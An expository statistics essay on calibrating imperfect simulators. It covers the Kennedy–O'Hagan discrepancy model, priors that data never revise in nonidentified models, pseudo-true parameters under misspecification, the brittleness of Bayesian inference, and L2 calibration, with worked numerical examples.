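### Two limits for the full posterior

Most users of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model report a posterior rather than a maximum-likelihood estimate, and equation 4.1 shows what happens to it. Suppose first that the analyst fixes σ² in advance. The terms −(n/2) log σ² and −½ log |Φₙ| don't involve θ, so they cancel when the posterior is rescaled to sum to one, and only Qₙ(θ)/2σ² is left. Since Qₙ(θ) approaches ‖ε(·, θ)‖², the posterior density approaches

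π(θ) exp( −‖ε(·, θ)‖² / 2σ² ),

up to a constant, where π is the prior on θ. Nothing in this expression grows with n. The posterior stops narrowing, and the prior on θ remains as a factor however many observations arrive.

When the errors were independent, every observation added a term to the log posterior odds. Here the prior links the errors at neighbouring inputs. Once the analyst knows a smooth remainder at 1,000 points, she can predict it almost perfectly at the next one for any θ. Every θ then predicts the next observation almost equally well, so that observation barely helps her choose between them.

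If the analyst estimates σ² instead, the result changes. With the usual prior proportional to 1/σ², averaging the likelihood over σ² gives

π(θ) Qₙ(θ)^(−n/2).

The odds of θ′ against another value θ are now the prior odds times (Qₙ(θ)/Qₙ(θ′))^(n/2). Because n is in the exponent, these odds grow without limit as n increases if θ has the larger native norm. The posterior therefore concentrates at θ′ under any prior that gives weight to the neighbourhood of θ′. Even with only the 11 points of Tuo and Wu's example, and equal prior odds, the odds of code 1 against code 3 would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ to one.

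In the straight-line example, the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 gives ‖ε‖² = (7/6)(θ − 0.964)² + 0.182. The two analysts from the previous section, with priors N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), both ended up at 0.75 when they ignored the simulator's error.

| Process variance | Design points | Mean, prior N(0, 1) | Mean, prior N(2, 1) | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, σ = 1 | unlimited | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
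| fixed, σ = 0.1 | unlimited | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.09 |
| estimated | 100 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.04 |
| estimated | 10,000 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.004 |

With σ fixed at 1, the two analysts still disagree by almost one unit, even though they know the true curve exactly. If they estimate σ, they agree on 0.964, which is neither the L2 projection nor a slope in the physical system. With the smoother Matérn kernel and the same ℓ, they would agree on 1.089.

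This resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Tuo and Wu report heuristic calculations suggesting that the prior on θ should have no effect on the limit in Theorem 4.2. This holds if the analyst estimates σ², as they assumed, but not if she fixes it.

When σ² is estimated, its most likely value for a given θ is Qₙ(θ)/n. Since Qₙ levels off, this estimate shrinks to zero as n grows, although the simulator's error stays the same size. With σ² so small, the prior makes discrepancies of that size almost impossible, and the posterior narrows around the θ whose discrepancy is least improbable. If the discrepancy were a draw from the Gaussian process, Qₙ/σ² would be a sum of n squared standard normal variables, so Qₙ would keep growing in proportion to n and the estimate of σ² would settle near the true value. If changing θ also altered the simulator's output by a function with finite native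 norm, the posterior for θ would stay spread out even though the prior for δ was exactly right. Theorem 4.2 therefore applies to discrepancies much smoother than those the prior generates.

Measurement noise complicates matters, but it doesn't bring back the ordinary kind of convergence. With σ² and v both fixed, the part of the expected log-likelihood that depends on θ is minus half of

min over g of { Σ (ε(xᵢ, θ) − g(xᵢ))² / v + ‖g‖² / σ² },

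where g is any function with a finite native norm. Choosing g equal to the remainder itself makes the sum vanish and leaves ‖ε(·, θ)‖²/σ². The expected penalty on a value of θ can therefore never exceed ‖ε(·, θ)‖²/2σ², whatever the sample size. When the analyst has to estimate the variances from noisy data, less is certain. Tuo and Wu suspect that Theorem 4.2 then fails and that the maximum-likelihood estimate may not converge at all. Overstall and McGree (2022), in *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*, derive the expected log-likelihood of the full model with noise. The covariance function still appears in it, so the values of θ that maximise it still depend on that choice.

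### A check against worked examples

Plumlee calls the prior on the simulator's error a "permanent fixture" in the parameter's posterior. In one of his examples, the simulator is θx and the true response is 4x + x sin 5x, for inputs between 0 and 1. The L2 projection is about 3.6. He generated 17 observations at inputs from 0 to 0.8, with noise of standard deviation 0.02. He used a N(0, 1) prior on θ and the smoother Matérn kernel above with ℓ = ½.

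When Plumlee ignored the discrepancy, the posterior was narrow and lay above 3.6, because the simulator's error changes a great deal between 0.8 and 1, where he had no data. The Kennedy–O'Hagan posterior was wider and lay mostly below the values he was interested in. This surprised him, because he put the minimiser of the native norm at around 3.1.

The limiting formula suggests two reasons for the shift. First, only the part of the interval from 0 to 0.8 enters the likelihood. Direct calculation with this kernel puts the minimiser at about 2.8 for that part, compared with about 3.4 (somewhat above Plumlee's figure) for the whole interval. Second, Plumlee's posterior for θ was normal, which is consistent with a fixed σ². If σ² is fixed, the N(0, 1) prior continues to pull the posterior towards zero, and the pull is stronger when σ² is larger.

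In another example, Plumlee estimated σ² from eight observations of a ball falling from a height of 8 with air resistance. The simulator leaves out the resistance, and its unknowns are the initial velocity and the acceleration due to gravity. Plumlee expected the posterior for the simulator's curve to narrow as he reduced the noise, but under the Kennedy–O'Hagan prior it remained wide even with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. We would expect this from Equation 4.1. When noise is negligible, the width depends on Qₙ(θ)^(−n/2), so with n = 8 a parameter value whose penalised sum is twice the minimum still has one-sixteenth of the maximum density, before allowing for the prior. Reducing the noise further can't narrow such a posterior much, but observing at more inputs can.

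### Why predictions can still be right

The model can still predict the physical response. Its prediction at a new input is the simulator's output plus the estimated discrepancy, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Suppose the analyst in the straight-line example measures x² without noise at inputs 0.1 apart, picks some θ, and estimates the discrepancy by joining the remainders x² − θx with straight lines. Her prediction is then never off by more than 0.0025 between 0 and 1, whether θ is 0 or 50, because the straight lines reproduce the −θx part of the remainder exactly, and this cancels the simulator's output θx.

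Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved a general version. They considered Matérn kernels and measurements without noise, and assumed that the kernel's parameters, σ² and θ all lie within fixed bounds. If the discrepancy at each θ is smooth enough, then for a sufficiently dense design the error of the predicted mean is at most

C h^ν ‖ε(·, θ)‖,

where ν is the smoothness of the kernel, h is again the largest distance to a design point, and the norm is a Sobolev norm, which measures a function together with its derivatives and is equivalent to the native norm here. The bound shrinks to zero for every permitted θ. It therefore also holds for any average over θ, including an average over a posterior that never narrows or narrows around a value nobody wanted. The predictive variance shrinks to zero too.

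They obtained a similar result for the posterior mode with noisy measurements at randomly chosen inputs, provided that the ratio of noise variance to process variance changes at a suitable rate with the sample size n. With one input variable and ν = 3/2, the average squared error of the predicted mean falls at the rate n^(−4/5). The predictive variance tends to the noise variance, which is the lowest expected squared error any method can achieve when predicting a new measurement.

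According to Tuo and Wu, calibration doesn't improve the rate at which predictions converge, but it can reduce the prediction error by a constant factor. The error bound has the size of the remainder, ‖ε(·, θ)‖, as a factor, and θ′ minimizes that size in the native norm. In the straight-line example with ℓ = 1, the norm is 0.43 at θ′ = 0.964 and 0.49 at the L2 projection of 0.75. A discrepancy model therefore has a slightly smaller remainder to fit at θ′, although the simulator alone predicts better at 0.75.

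The guarantee covers only the region that the design fills. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to its prior mean of zero, so the prediction is just the simulator's output. At x = 2, the true response is 4, but an analyst using the exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.1 would predict about 2θ, which is 1.6 at that kernel's minimiser, θ = 0.812. The choice of θ therefore matters again in this region, and the data do not correct for it.

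### The case for using θ and the discrepancy together

Defenders of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model can say that its critics judge only its treatment of θ, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan offered a joint model for θ and δ, largely for prediction. As Plumlee notes, they never formally defined the parameter; later writers identified it with the minimiser of the native norm. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, summarises their argument for the discrepancy term, which is that it acknowledges additional uncertainty and mitigates over-fitting of θ. Theorem 4.2 contradicts neither claim, and the wide interval in the chemical-decay example illustrates the first.

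On this view, the answer should be expected to depend on the prior. If any θ fits perfectly with a suitable δ, then only beliefs about δ can favour one value of θ over another, and a method that ignored those beliefs would need some other basis for its answer. *mogp-emulator's Discussion: Why Model Discrepancy?*, part of a software package's documentation, goes further and denies that the discrepancy has a true value of its own. It treats the discrepancy as a convenient representation of a difference that is really extremely complex.

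Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, use the example of a simple machine to show that leaving out the discrepancy term may produce biased and overconfident estimates. Modelling the discrepancy with a Gaussian process gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter values only when the prior on the discrepancy was realistic. They conclude that the parameter θ and the discrepancy δ are confounded and that only meaningful prior information can separate them.

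The decay example shows what such information could look like. Suppose a chemist knows that an unknown amount c of the substance never reacts. The simulator's error must then have the form c(1 − exp(−θt)), so the model becomes (5 − c) exp(−θt) + c. Noise-free data at a range of times would determine θ = 1.7 and c = 1.5 exactly. This requires the specific fact about the chemistry, and a general preference for smooth errors would not be enough. A zero-mean Gaussian process with a standard kernel also assigns equal probability to positive and negative errors, though here the error can only be positive.

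Kennedy and O'Hagan describe calibration as adjusting the parameters until the simulator fits the observed data, but Tuo and Wu object that Code 1 in their example does not fit. They grant that a norm that penalises oscillation would be appropriate if oscillation mattered physically, for instance because it was related to the energy of the system. They object to letting the kernel determine whether oscillation is penalised when the analyst chose the kernel for another reason, often convenience.

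The defence is strongest for an engineer who wants to predict welds from the same machine, within the range of loads and currents she has tested. It is much weaker if she wants the contact resistance for a different machine, because the discrepancy that made up for errors in the estimate is specific to the first machine. For those who want to report θ by itself, L2 calibration and Plumlee's orthogonal priors define the parameter first, so its meaning no longer depends on the kernel.

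## When beliefs about the model's error still matter with unlimited data

With a fixed process variance, the Kennedy–O'Hagan posterior eventually stops narrowing, and the analyst's priors on θ and on the discrepancy continue to affect it however much data there is. Something similar happens whenever the data do not identify a parameter. Econometricians have worked out which beliefs data can revise in such cases, and when a Bayesian who admits that her model is wrong should still converge to the pseudo-true value.

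### The part of the prior that data never revise

Suppose the distribution of the data depends only on a quantity φ, while the analyst wants to know λ. Bayes' rule gives

p(φ, λ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) p(φ) p(λ | φ).

The data change the belief about λ only through φ, so p(λ | φ) is the same in the posterior as in the prior. With unlimited data, the posterior for φ concentrates on the true value φ₀, and the posterior for λ converges to p(λ | φ₀).

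Suppose 80% of people respond to a survey, and half of the respondents answer yes. The share of yes in the whole population could be anywhere from 40%, if all nonrespondents would have said no, to 60%, if all would have said yes. An analyst who considers every split among the nonrespondents equally likely will believe that every value from 40% to 60% is equally likely. Another analyst, who is sure that nonrespondents resemble respondents, will conclude that the share is exactly 50%. Surveying more people would not bring the two analysts closer together if the response rate and the share of yes answers stayed the same.

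Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, concludes that Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model is always possible with a proper prior on all the parameters, meaning one that integrates to 1. But for some quantities, the posterior is identical to the prior. An analyst who tries to avoid this with an improper prior, such as a flat one over the whole real line, may get an improper posterior too.

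Both analysts learn from the survey that the overall share is between 40% and 60%. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this as indirect learning, in which the data determine φ, and φ limits the range of λ. But the analysts can't learn from the survey whether nonrespondents resemble respondents. Suppose an analyst gives the assumption that they do even odds against an unrestricted alternative, with the same beliefs about respondents under both. Since both hypotheses predict the same responses, the odds stay even. In other cases in the paper, the weight on a restriction converges to a value strictly between zero and one, so the data never fully support or refute it.

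Bayesian and frequentist intervals also differ here. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples Bayesian highest-density sets leave out part of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it. In the survey, the analyst with the even spread could report 40.5% to 59.5% as her 95% interval. This leaves out 40.2%, though nothing in the data counts against it, because her prior gives the ends of the range little probability.

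One response is to stop choosing a single p(λ | φ). *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes Giacomini and Kitagawa's proposal to combine one prior for φ with every possible conditional distribution for λ. With unlimited survey data, the posterior means then cover the whole range from 40% to 60%. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) also places a prior only on the identified part, which in its models is the choice probabilities. It computes the identified set for each posterior draw of those probabilities, which gives a posterior for the set itself.

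*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* shows that data can still inform beliefs about λ when the prior links it to φ, and in some situations can even identify λ, although frequentist theory classes it as nonidentified. Data do not change the conditional belief p(λ | φ), but that belief may be so narrow that knowing φ is enough to determine λ. All the information about λ beyond its possible range then comes from the assumed link.

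### Known data, unknown error

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, bring this reasoning to misspecified models. Like Molinari, they suppose that the analyst already knows the distribution of the data. Their model states that Y = Xθ, where Y lists k features of that distribution, X is a known matrix and θ contains p unknowns, with k greater than p. In reality,

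Y = Xθ + η,

and the error η is unknown. They assume that θ has a meaning outside the model, such as the average effect of a treatment in a population, so it has a true value even if no θ satisfies the model. In one of their examples, Y holds the log-odds of a yes at several values of a known input, and θ holds the log-odds at two values that nobody has observed yet.

To illustrate their argument, suppose two laboratories measure the same physical constant by different methods, each so often that random noise averages out. One gets 1 and the other gets 3. Here Y = (1, 3), X = (1, 1), and η contains the two laboratories' biases.

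The analyst scores each θ by its weighted misfit,

Q(θ) = (Y − Xθ)ᵀ W (Y − Xθ),

where the matrix W says how much each feature counts. The pseudo-true value θ_W minimises Q, and J is the misfit that remains there. If the two laboratories count equally, Q(θ) = (1 − θ)² + (3 − θ)² = 2 + 2(θ − 2)², so θ_W = 2 and J = 2.

Without restrictions on η, the identified set for the constant is the entire real line. If the constant is really 5, the biases are −4 and −2. We can split them into a shared part, −3 for both, and an opposing part, −1 and +1. We can detect only the opposing part, because it makes the laboratories disagree and its squares sum to J. The shared part moves both results by the same amount, so it does not affect J, but it is the only part that moves the pseudo-true value away from the truth.

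Andrews and colleagues make the same split in the general case. After weighting, the detectable error is the component of η that no change in θ could imitate, and the undetectable error is the component that looks exactly like a change in θ. Their squared lengths add up to the total squared error, so J sets a lower limit on the total but no upper limit. To draw any conclusion about θ, an analyst needs a belief about how large the undetectable error is likely to be compared with the detectable one.

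### Priors that treat all directions alike

The posterior for θ is proportional to the prior π(θ) times the prior density of the error, as in the Kennedy–O'Hagan model without measurement noise. Here, that density is evaluated at Y − Xθ.

Andrews and colleagues restrict attention to Bayesians for whom the function Q contains everything that the data have to offer about θ. They also assume that the error prior is smooth, has mean zero and does not depend on X. Their Proposition 1 states that these Bayesians are exactly the ones whose error density depends on η only through ηᵀWη, so that

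posterior(θ) ∝ π(θ) f(Q(θ))

for some function f, which may itself vary with θ and W. The proof takes logarithms and differentiates with respect to both θ and Y, which removes every term that involves only one of them. What remains is a function of ηᵀWη times a possible factor exp(aᵀη), and the mean-zero assumption forces a to be zero.

They call such priors rotation-invariant. In the laboratory example the density is constant on circles, so biases of (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.41, 0) are equally plausible. An analyst with this prior considers a shared bias no more likely than opposing biases of the same size. (Zero-mean Gaussian process discrepancies also fit this description if W is the inverse of the kernel matrix.)

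Rotation invariance restricts the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on f. To study small errors, Andrews and colleagues replace f(ηᵀWη) with f(ηᵀWη/c) and let c shrink to zero. They show in Proposition 2 that the posterior then concentrates on the pseudo-true value if f does not vary with θ or W, never increases and has thin tails, meaning that f(au)/f(u) tends to zero as u grows, for every a above 1. The normal density meets these conditions. The prior on θ only needs to be continuous and positive at θ_W.

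With normal errors of variance c and a flat prior on θ, the posterior in the laboratory example is N(2, c/2). For an analyst who sets c to 0.01, the posterior standard deviation is 0.07. She expected the two laboratories to differ by about 0.14, but they differ by 2. Under her prior, a gap that large has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. She responds by assuming the total error is as small as the gap allows, which puts θ almost exactly at 2.

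An analyst with such beliefs needs only the pseudo-true value. Andrews and colleagues prove that her best decision converges to the one that would be best if θ_W were the true value, at least for bounded loss functions that change smoothly enough. But she must consider serious error nearly impossible beforehand and, after finding it, still believe that there is no more of it than she can see. Andrews and colleagues doubt that analysts hold such beliefs in many economic applications, and the beliefs would be just as strange for a physicist looking at these two laboratories.

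### One doubt in a million

Suppose the analyst is almost sure that the errors are tiny, but gives a small probability q to a broad prior that allows errors of any size. If J is above zero, her posterior converges, as c shrinks, to the posterior she would have had under the broad prior alone (Proposition 4). This holds for any q above zero and any broad prior with positive density everywhere. If J is exactly zero, her posterior still concentrates on the pseudo-true value.

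In the table the broad prior gives each laboratory's bias a variance of 1, and q is one in a million.

| Variance c of the tiny errors | Posterior standard deviation without the doubt | Posterior probability of the broad prior | Posterior standard deviation with the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.3% | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 98% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | over 99.9% | 0.71 |

The narrow prior gives the gap of 2 a density proportional to exp(−1/c)/√c, which falls rapidly towards zero as c shrinks, while the broad prior's density there does not change. At c = 0.01 the gap favours the broad prior by a factor of about 10⁴², so it hardly matters if the broad prior started with a probability of only one in a million. Andrews and colleagues compare this to testing the model before using it, because the data reject the narrow prior when the misfit is clear.

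The analyst's beliefs about large errors then determine the answer, even if she thought such errors very unlikely. Suppose one analyst's broad prior gives the first laboratory's bias a variance of 1 and the second's a variance of 9, and a colleague's prior swaps these variances. With the same tiny q and vanishing c, and flat priors on θ, their posterior means are 1.2 and 2.8. Both analysts know the data distribution exactly, and both would have called the model essentially correct before they saw the gap.

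### Heavy tails

The doubt doesn't need to be a separate component. It can also sit in the tails of a single prior, as in the multivariate t distribution, whose density falls off like a power of the distance. Let the error have a t prior with three degrees of freedom. For very small c, the density at θ = 3, where the squared misfit is 4, compared with that at θ = 2, where it is 2, is

(4/2)^(−5/2) ≈ 0.18.

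The scale c has cancelled. Under the normal prior the same ratio is exp(−1/c), or about 10⁻⁴³ at c = 0.01.

As c shrinks to zero, the posterior under a t prior doesn't collapse to a point. If the prior has degrees of freedom a, the limit is proportional to π(θ) times a t density centred at θ_W, with ν = a + k − p degrees of freedom and scale matrix J (ν XᵀWX)⁻¹. In the laboratory example with a = 3 and a flat prior on θ, the 95% interval is 2 ± 1.39. A larger misfit widens the posterior, and more features relative to unknowns make its tails thinner. With a pure power law, f(u) = u^(−α), the posterior is the same for every c.

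The tails determine how much hidden error the analyst infers from the error she can see. If she learns that the total error exceeds some threshold, a thin-tailed prior with small c implies that the excess is negligible, while a t prior implies that it may well be a sizeable fraction of the threshold, however large the threshold is. Whether she should treat the pseudo-true value as the truth depends on whether her beliefs about errors much larger than any she expects fall off like a normal density or like a power law, and few analysts could say which.

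### An interval whose width grows with the misfit

Although these posteriors disagree, Andrews and colleagues found an interval that works, in a particular sense, for all rotation-invariant priors. For a combination vᵀθ of the unknowns, it is

vᵀθ_W ± √(J/(k − p)) · σ_v · t,

where σ_v = √(vᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹v) and t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. The analyst has to choose W but sets no limit on the size of the error. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so only their relative sizes matter.

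For the two laboratories, J/(k − p) = 2 and σ_v = 0.71, so the product of the first two factors is 1. The 95% critical value with one degree of freedom is 12.7, and the interval runs from −10.7 to 14.7.

The interval is this wide because the undetectable error can be many times larger than the detectable one. In the plane of the two biases, a rotation-invariant prior makes every direction of the error equally likely. The undetectable part is more than 12.7 times the detectable part only if the error points within 4.5 degrees of the diagonal, where both biases are equal. These directions lie on both sides of each end of the diagonal, so they cover 18 of the 360 degrees, or 5%. This holds for an error of any size, so the interval doesn't require a bound on the error.

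With equal weights, this is the textbook t interval for a mean, with laboratories in place of random observations. If ten laboratories disagreed as much as these two, with a standard deviation of 1.41 between their results, the half-width would be 1.01. But this improvement relies heavily on rotation invariance. A bias shared by all ten laboratories lies along one of ten perpendicular directions, so under the prior its expected share of the total squared error is only a tenth. If all ten used the same faulty reference sample, the analyst would get a narrow interval around the wrong value. If their results agreed exactly, J would be zero and the interval would shrink to a point.

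Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that informative inference is possible because the priors restrict the direction of the error. Their key assumption is that a researcher's weights reflect her beliefs about which errors are likely. As evidence that some researchers already choose weights this way, they cite a study of wealth inequality whose modellers gave some features ten times the weight of others. The modellers said they did this because matching the tail of the wealth distribution was a fundamental objective. But a modeller could have that objective without believing that her model errs less in the tail.

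The 95% also differs from ordinary coverage because it averages over the prior instead of over repeated samples. The data distribution is known, so nothing varies between samples, and for a given θ the interval either contains it or doesn't. Proposition 5 says that before seeing the data, every Bayesian in the class gives the interval a 95% chance of containing the true value. After seeing the data, she may strongly disagree with that figure. The analyst with c = 0.01 is practically certain that the constant lies between −10.7 and 14.7, and would consider the interval far too wide. Someone who was already sure that the constant was close to 40 is just as certain that it lies outside the interval. Andrews and colleagues note that only the whole real line is guaranteed some minimum positive probability after the data are seen, whichever prior in the class is used.

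The same formula covers finite samples if η includes sampling noise as well as misspecification and the prior on their sum is rotation-invariant. It extends approximately to nonlinear models if the misspecification is small, about the size of the sampling error. It does not apply when k equals p, because a model with as many unknowns as features fits perfectly even if it is wrong. There is then no detectable error from which to judge the undetectable part.

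### Bounding the error instead

Other econometricians avoid priors on the error and simply assume a limit on its size. If the squared error is at most d², the identified set contains every θ with Q(θ) ≤ d². For a single combination vᵀθ it is

vᵀθ_W ± σ_v √(d² − J).

The table compares this set, for d² = 3, with the interval of Andrews and colleagues.

| Results of the two laboratories | J | Set with squared error at most 3 | 95% interval |
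|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 ± 1.22 | 2 ± 0 |
| 1.2 and 2.8 | 1.28 | 2 ± 0.93 | 2 ± 10.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 ± 0.71 | 2 ± 12.7 |
| 0.8 and 3.2 | 2.88 | 2 ± 0.24 | 2 ± 15.2 |
| 0.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 | empty | 2 ± 19.1 |

The more the laboratories disagree, the narrower the bounded set becomes, because the bound limits the total squared error. If that total cannot exceed 3 and the disagreement accounts for 2, only 1 is left for a shared bias. This reasoning is sound if the analyst knows the bound. If she guessed it, a misfit that accounts for most of the allowed error is a reason to doubt the guess, but the formula still gives a more precise answer about θ. Andrews and colleagues point out that other researchers avoid this behaviour with confidence intervals of fixed length.

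An empty identified set at least warns that the model is wrong, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* uses the posterior probability that the set is empty as a diagnostic for misspecification. It also offers a "pseudo-identified set" as the target when the model fails. In the table the warning comes late, because at 0.8 and 3.2 the set is not empty and is narrower than for any better-fitting pair.

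I wouldn't trust either column in the top row. When two laboratories agree exactly, they may both be right or may share a bias, and we can't tell which from the data. The set gives 1.22 because the analyst chose 3 as the bound, and the interval gives 0 because a purely shared bias would be a coincidence under a rotation-invariant prior.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, reached a more alarming conclusion by allowing the whole model to vary slightly. They begin with a problem where small mistakes do little harm. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 0.91. Now suppose the other coins actually land heads 49% of the time, but an analyst assumes they are fair and that the bag holds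 100 coins. She still gets about 0.91, while the correct answer is about 0.93.

The result is different for continuous data. Their Theorem 1 measures the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For any model and prior, and any small distance, if the analyst records the data precisely enough, the models within that distance lead to posterior estimates that cover at least the whole range the original prior allowed for the quantity of interest. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values, under the weak condition that the model gives vanishing probability to vanishingly small regions.

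They show how this can happen when an analyst estimates the mean of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation at ½. In model a, a parameter θ with a uniform prior moves the distribution from one end of the interval to the other, and the posterior estimate of the mean is ½. Model b is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it multiplies the density by 10⁻⁹ in a narrow gap around ½. The total variation distance between the models is at most a constant times the width of the gap, which can be as small as we like. But if the analyst records the observation to a precision finer than the gap's width, the observation is almost impossible under model b unless θ is at least 0.999. The posterior probability of such values rises from 0.1% to about 99.9%, and the estimated mean is close to 1. If model b instead exempted only values of θ near 0, the estimated mean would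 be close to 0.

Theorem 2 reaches a similar conclusion when the analyst specifies only finitely many features of her prior. Suppose she wants the mean of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and has fixed a prior for its first m moments (the averages of x, x² and so on). Her prior estimate of the mean is ½. After one observation recorded to within Δ, the largest posterior estimate compatible with what she specified is at least

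1 − 4e (2mΔ/e)^(1/(2m+1)).

With one moment and Δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 0.99. With ten moments, Δ would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the formula to guarantee even 0.9. Owhadi and colleagues read the formula as suggesting that, at a fixed precision, brittleness does not persist once the analyst specifies enough moments.

These results are consistent with the convergence theorems for misspecified models, which describe what happens as data accumulate under a fixed model and prior. The brittleness theorems concern the most extreme answer that any neighbouring model gives for fixed data. The two analysts in the straight-line example would still agree on 0.75.

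### Replies to the brittleness results

One could object that nobody would propose model b, because its gap sits exactly where the observation fell, so someone would have to build it after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects their result on these grounds must also reject that kind of analysis. I think this defends the theorem but limits what follows from it. The theorem shows that small total variation distance is too weak a standard to guarantee similar conclusions, but it doesn't show that two analysts who wrote their models down beforehand are likely to reach opposite ones. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

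A related objection is that the worst priors make the observed data extremely improbable. To address it, Owhadi and colleagues required every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a fixed reference value. They then estimated the probability of exceeding ¾ when the prior fixes the expected mean at ⅜. The largest possible prior estimate is 0.5. If α = 1, the posterior estimate can't exceed 0.5 either, but then every distribution gives the data the same probability, so nobody learns anything from them. The limit rises to 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. If a factor γ applies to each of n observations separately, the limit becomes 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1.1, this is 0.87 after 10 observations and above 0.999 after 50. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because an analyst can learn from data only if her hypotheses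 give them different probabilities.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) explains the brittleness mathematically and recovers stability by using a different distance between likelihoods. Model b suggests why that can work. Total variation compares the models over all possible observations, whereas Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the observation that occurred. If two models give the actual data probabilities within a factor α of each other at every θ, the posterior odds between any two values of θ differ by at most a factor of α², or about 2% when α = 1.01. But α must bound the ratio for the whole data set, and a 1% error per observation compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand observations.

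The brittleness papers had a mixed reception. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, lists them among challenges to Bayesian inference that he considers unanswered. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, stresses that the estimates' poor performance depends on the class of priors and on how one measures robustness. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, accept that inference is robust when the class of priors has finitely many dimensions, but they find the extreme bounds when the analyst fixes finitely many features and leaves infinitely many open. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) notes that Bahadur and Savage, and later Donoho, had proved similar results for statistical estimators in general, not only Bayesian ones.

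Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models when information is limited, and checking a fitted model by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. Coarser data would also help. If the gap in model b is a millionth wide and the analyst records the observation only to the nearest tenth, the two models give that record almost the same probability, and both lead to an estimate near ½. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, as Jewson explains, builds this coarsening into the inference by conditioning on the data falling in a neighbourhood of the observed values. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that brittleness arises in the limit of infinitely fine data, but leaves open whether coarsening gives robust inferences in general.

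## Methods that make the calibration target unique

Kennedy and O'Hagan left the parameter θ undefined, so in effect the kernel defined it. Later methods either define θ before choosing a prior or use facts that rule out some of its possible values. A definition can give every analyst the same target without teaching them anything more about the physical system, so for each method we need to check whether the uniqueness comes from a definition or from such facts.

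### L2 calibration

Tuo and Wu proposed taking the L2 projection as the meaning of θ. Their justification is prediction. If the next input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, the simulator's expected squared error is proportional to

∫ (y(x) − f(x, θ))² dx,

where y(x) is the true mean response, and the L2 projection θ* minimises this squared distance.

The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the measurements without using the simulator, then chooses the θ that brings the simulator closest to this curve over the whole region. Suppose she measures the earlier example's true curve, x², without noise at 11 inputs 0.1 apart and joins the results with straight lines. Fitting the simulator θx to this curve gives θ = 0.7525, close to the target of 0.75. Ordinary least squares on the same 11 points gives 0.786, because it weights x = 1 as heavily as its neighbours, although that point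 represents only half as much of the interval. With 21 points the two estimates are 0.7506 and 0.768.

Tuo and Wu's Theorem 5.4 gives the rate of convergence for noise-free data. It assumes that θ* is unique and lies inside the permitted range, that the squared distance curves upwards there, and that the true response has a finite native norm. If the kernel has 2k continuous derivatives, the error in the estimate of θ* is at most a constant times h^k, where h is the largest distance to a design point. Under a stronger smoothness condition on the response, the bound improves to a constant times h^(2k). With k = 2, halving h divides the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. Halving h takes about twice as many measurements with one input variable and about 16 times as many with four. Changing the kernel can change the rate of convergence, but the estimate still converges to θ*.

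If the simulator is slow, the analyst has to replace it with an emulator fitted to a limited number of runs. The bound is then the larger of two terms, one for gaps between physical measurements and one for gaps between simulator runs, so measuring more welds can't make up for too few runs.

Tuo and Wu also showed how to repair the Kennedy–O'Hagan method itself. In the straight-line example, shortening the kernel's correlation length moved the minimiser of the native norm towards the L2 projection. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the L2 projection if the correlation length shrinks to zero more slowly than h. But they gave no rule for choosing the length at a given sample size, and they recommended L2 calibration instead.

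L2 calibration has a unique target because its definition fixes the region, the weight on each part of it and the measure of distance. In Plumlee's earlier example, where the true response is 4x + x sin 5x, the best value falls from about 3.6 to about 3.2 if the loss also includes the squared error in the slope. Analysts who agree on the loss will agree on the target whatever their priors, but the data can't determine which loss they should use.

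### A posterior for the projection

L2 calibration gives a single estimate of θ. Xie and Xu turned it into a Bayesian method by placing a Gaussian process prior on the physical response instead of on the discrepancy. Their Bayesian projected calibration draws many response curves from the resulting posterior and finds the best-fitting θ for each. In the straight-line example, a drawn curve g gives θ = 3∫x g(x) dx, and the distribution of these values is the posterior for θ.

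The prior on θ therefore follows from the prior on response curves and is not specified separately, so an engineer with independent evidence about contact resistance has no direct way to include that evidence.

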